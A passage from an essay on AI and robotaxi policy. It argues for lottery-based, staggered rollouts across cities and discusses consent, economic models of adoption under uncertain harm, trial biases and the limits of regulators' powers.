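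This is a strong argument against a twenty-year wait, but a much weaker one against a lottery that makes some cities wait a year. Suppose each of the twelve cities has 2,900 traffic injuries a year, as San Francisco does, and robotaxis would prevent 2 percent of them. The three waves would then result in about 350 more injuries than opening all twelve cities in month 7. If robotaxis instead raised injuries by 2 percent, the waves would prevent about 350. If the operator could not have opened more than four cities at a time anyway, the lottery would not change the total number of injuries in either case.

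Opponents argue that nobody should test a dangerous machine on the public without consent and prior proof of safety. Pedestrians near a robotaxi, unlike its passengers, have not agreed to the risk. Medicine requires evidence from earlier trials before a drug reaches large numbers of patients, and each patient can refuse it. Calling a rollout an experiment can make the problem worse, because it gives the regulator its own reason to expose people to risk.

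Part of this objection applies to every launch, including those from which nobody learns anything. Pedestrians in San Diego didn't consent to Waymo's commercial schedule either. A lottery only decides which city goes first. It can't make up for insufficient evidence that the cars should be on the street at all, so every city in the draw should already have passed the same safety checks.

Regulators can't get consent from every person who uses a street. Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole villages or hospitals, and they normally seek consent from someone who can speak for the group. An elected council could give consent for a city, after publishing the known risks and the stopping rule. A council's vote protects people less than a patient's right to refuse does, because residents who object still share the streets with everyone else.

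The case for a lottery is also strongest while the effects of a rollout are uncertain. If the regulator already knew that robotaxis reduced injuries, holding cities back to measure the reduction would be hard to defend. Waymo's injury rate per mile is now well established, but the service's effect on a whole city's crashes, ambulances and public transport is still uncertain.

### Does learning require adoption?

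Economists have modelled how fast society should adopt AI when it might turn out to be harmful, and two of the models have opposite implications.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that can spread through every sector of the economy and improves faster than the old one. The technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become. As years pass without trouble, people become more confident that no disaster is coming. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

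They illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. That chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years in their slower-growth case and almost 60 in the faster one. A more powerful technology should thus be adopted more slowly, since it would do more damage if it proved disastrous and a short delay loses little of its long-run value.

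The key assumption is that how fast society learns about the danger depends only on time, not on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early use might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only through use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it. Full adoption therefore reveals by the second period whether the technology is harmful.

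Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that people value next period at 0.9 of this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn by adopting and can reverse its decision, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 percent. At 35 percent, for instance, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. But there is a 65 percent chance that the technology proves safe, and the expected gain from that in the second period is 0.585. (The general threshold is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on next period. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff formula.)

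But if adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than they would without the chance to learn. Someone who expects it to be harmful may still want a limited trial, because good results could change their mind. In later work, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance.

Robotaxis fit Gans's assumptions fairly well. Waymo's trouble with construction zones showed up on public roads despite months of testing, and the company could withdraw from every freeway in a day. A chatbot in schools is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

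Neither model accounts for how carefully anyone looks for harm. Years of robotaxi service in Phoenix, for example, did not reveal the problem with school buses. In Gans's formula, launching in a third of the cities gives a one in three chance of discovering a harm. In the twelve-city example, launching in four cities, also a third, with a proper comparison gave about a four in five chance of detecting a 40-second delay. Planning the comparison therefore lets regulators learn more without exposing more people, which should appeal to both sides of this argument. It would not help with harms that are too slow or too rare for any rollout to reveal in time.

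Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait. This protects people, but it is a poor experiment, because if marketing adopts AI first and medicine last, differences in their outcomes reflect the sectors as much as the AI. Once regulators allow AI in medicine, a lottery to decide which hospitals adopt it first would both protect patients and show the effects of AI more clearly.

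### Careful companies, reluctant cities and missing powers

A company that knows it is in a trial may behave unusually well. It could send its newest cars to the first cities, hire more remote staff or keep the cars off difficult streets. The trial would make the service look safer than it will be later. In a stepped-wedge trial every city takes its turn as a trial city, so this extra care would have to last until the final wave. The regulator can also record the number of cars per remote operator and the software version in each city, and continue measuring after the trial ends. If the extra care turns out to improve safety, the regulator can make it a permanent condition of the permit.

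Cities may refuse to take part. A refusal before the lottery does little damage, although the results then apply only to cities willing to have robotaxis. A refusal after the lottery is worse because it can bias the comparison. If two of the four cities in wave 1 back out because their residents are unusually worried about traffic, the remaining two no longer resemble the cities still waiting. The researcher should keep all four in wave 1 for the analysis and report an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being assigned to wave 1. Since only half of those cities would have robotaxis, a true delay of 20 seconds would appear as about 10. Dividing the estimate by one half would correct this but double the margin of error. It is simpler to get each council's commitment before the lottery.

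The hardest objection to answer is that the regulator may not control the order of the rollout. A permit allows a company to launch but doesn't oblige it to, so a lottery could put Sacramento first and Waymo could decide not to launch there. California's regulators have no authority over launches in Texas or Florida, and many American cities can't refuse or delay robotaxis because state law overrides them. In the EU, one national authority can't stop a company from launching a chatbot in a neighboring country.

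In *Randomizing Law* (2011), the legal scholars Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin proposed that governments randomly assign people or companies to different legal rules, as medical researchers assign patients to drugs. They accept that some policies are unsuitable for random assignment and that it faces ethical obstacles. Under their proposal, once governments have more experience with these experiments, agencies would normally have to publish a "randomization impact statement" justifying the policies they adopt. In a separate article, Abramowicz argues that courts should defer more to an agency that runs a randomised experiment than to one that imposes a policy without experimental evidence.

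They also expect experiments to make political agreement easier, because each side believes the results will prove it right. PROGRESA offers some support for this. After the opposition won Mexico's presidency in 2000, the new government kept and expanded the programme, which many people attribute to the evaluation. New York might be a good place to test the idea, since robotaxi companies and their critics there disagree about facts that a trial could measure. But the losing side can always find fault with an experiment, which is another reason to agree on the outcome measure and the stopping rule before the trial starts.

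Regulators who can't set the rollout order could offer companies something in return for control over it. A state could promise a faster decision on all twelve cities to a company that accepts a lottery. Or it could issue only four permits every six months and draw the cities itself. That would give it firm control but delay a company that could have gone faster, so the harm in the injury example would be real.

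For software, the company is best placed to randomise the rollout. Large technology companies already run tens of thousands of experiments a year, according to Xiong and colleagues, mostly to find out which features and products work best. A company that plans to launch a chatbot feature in twenty countries over a year could use the same tools to randomise the order of the countries, and it would need nobody's permission where the feature is already legal.
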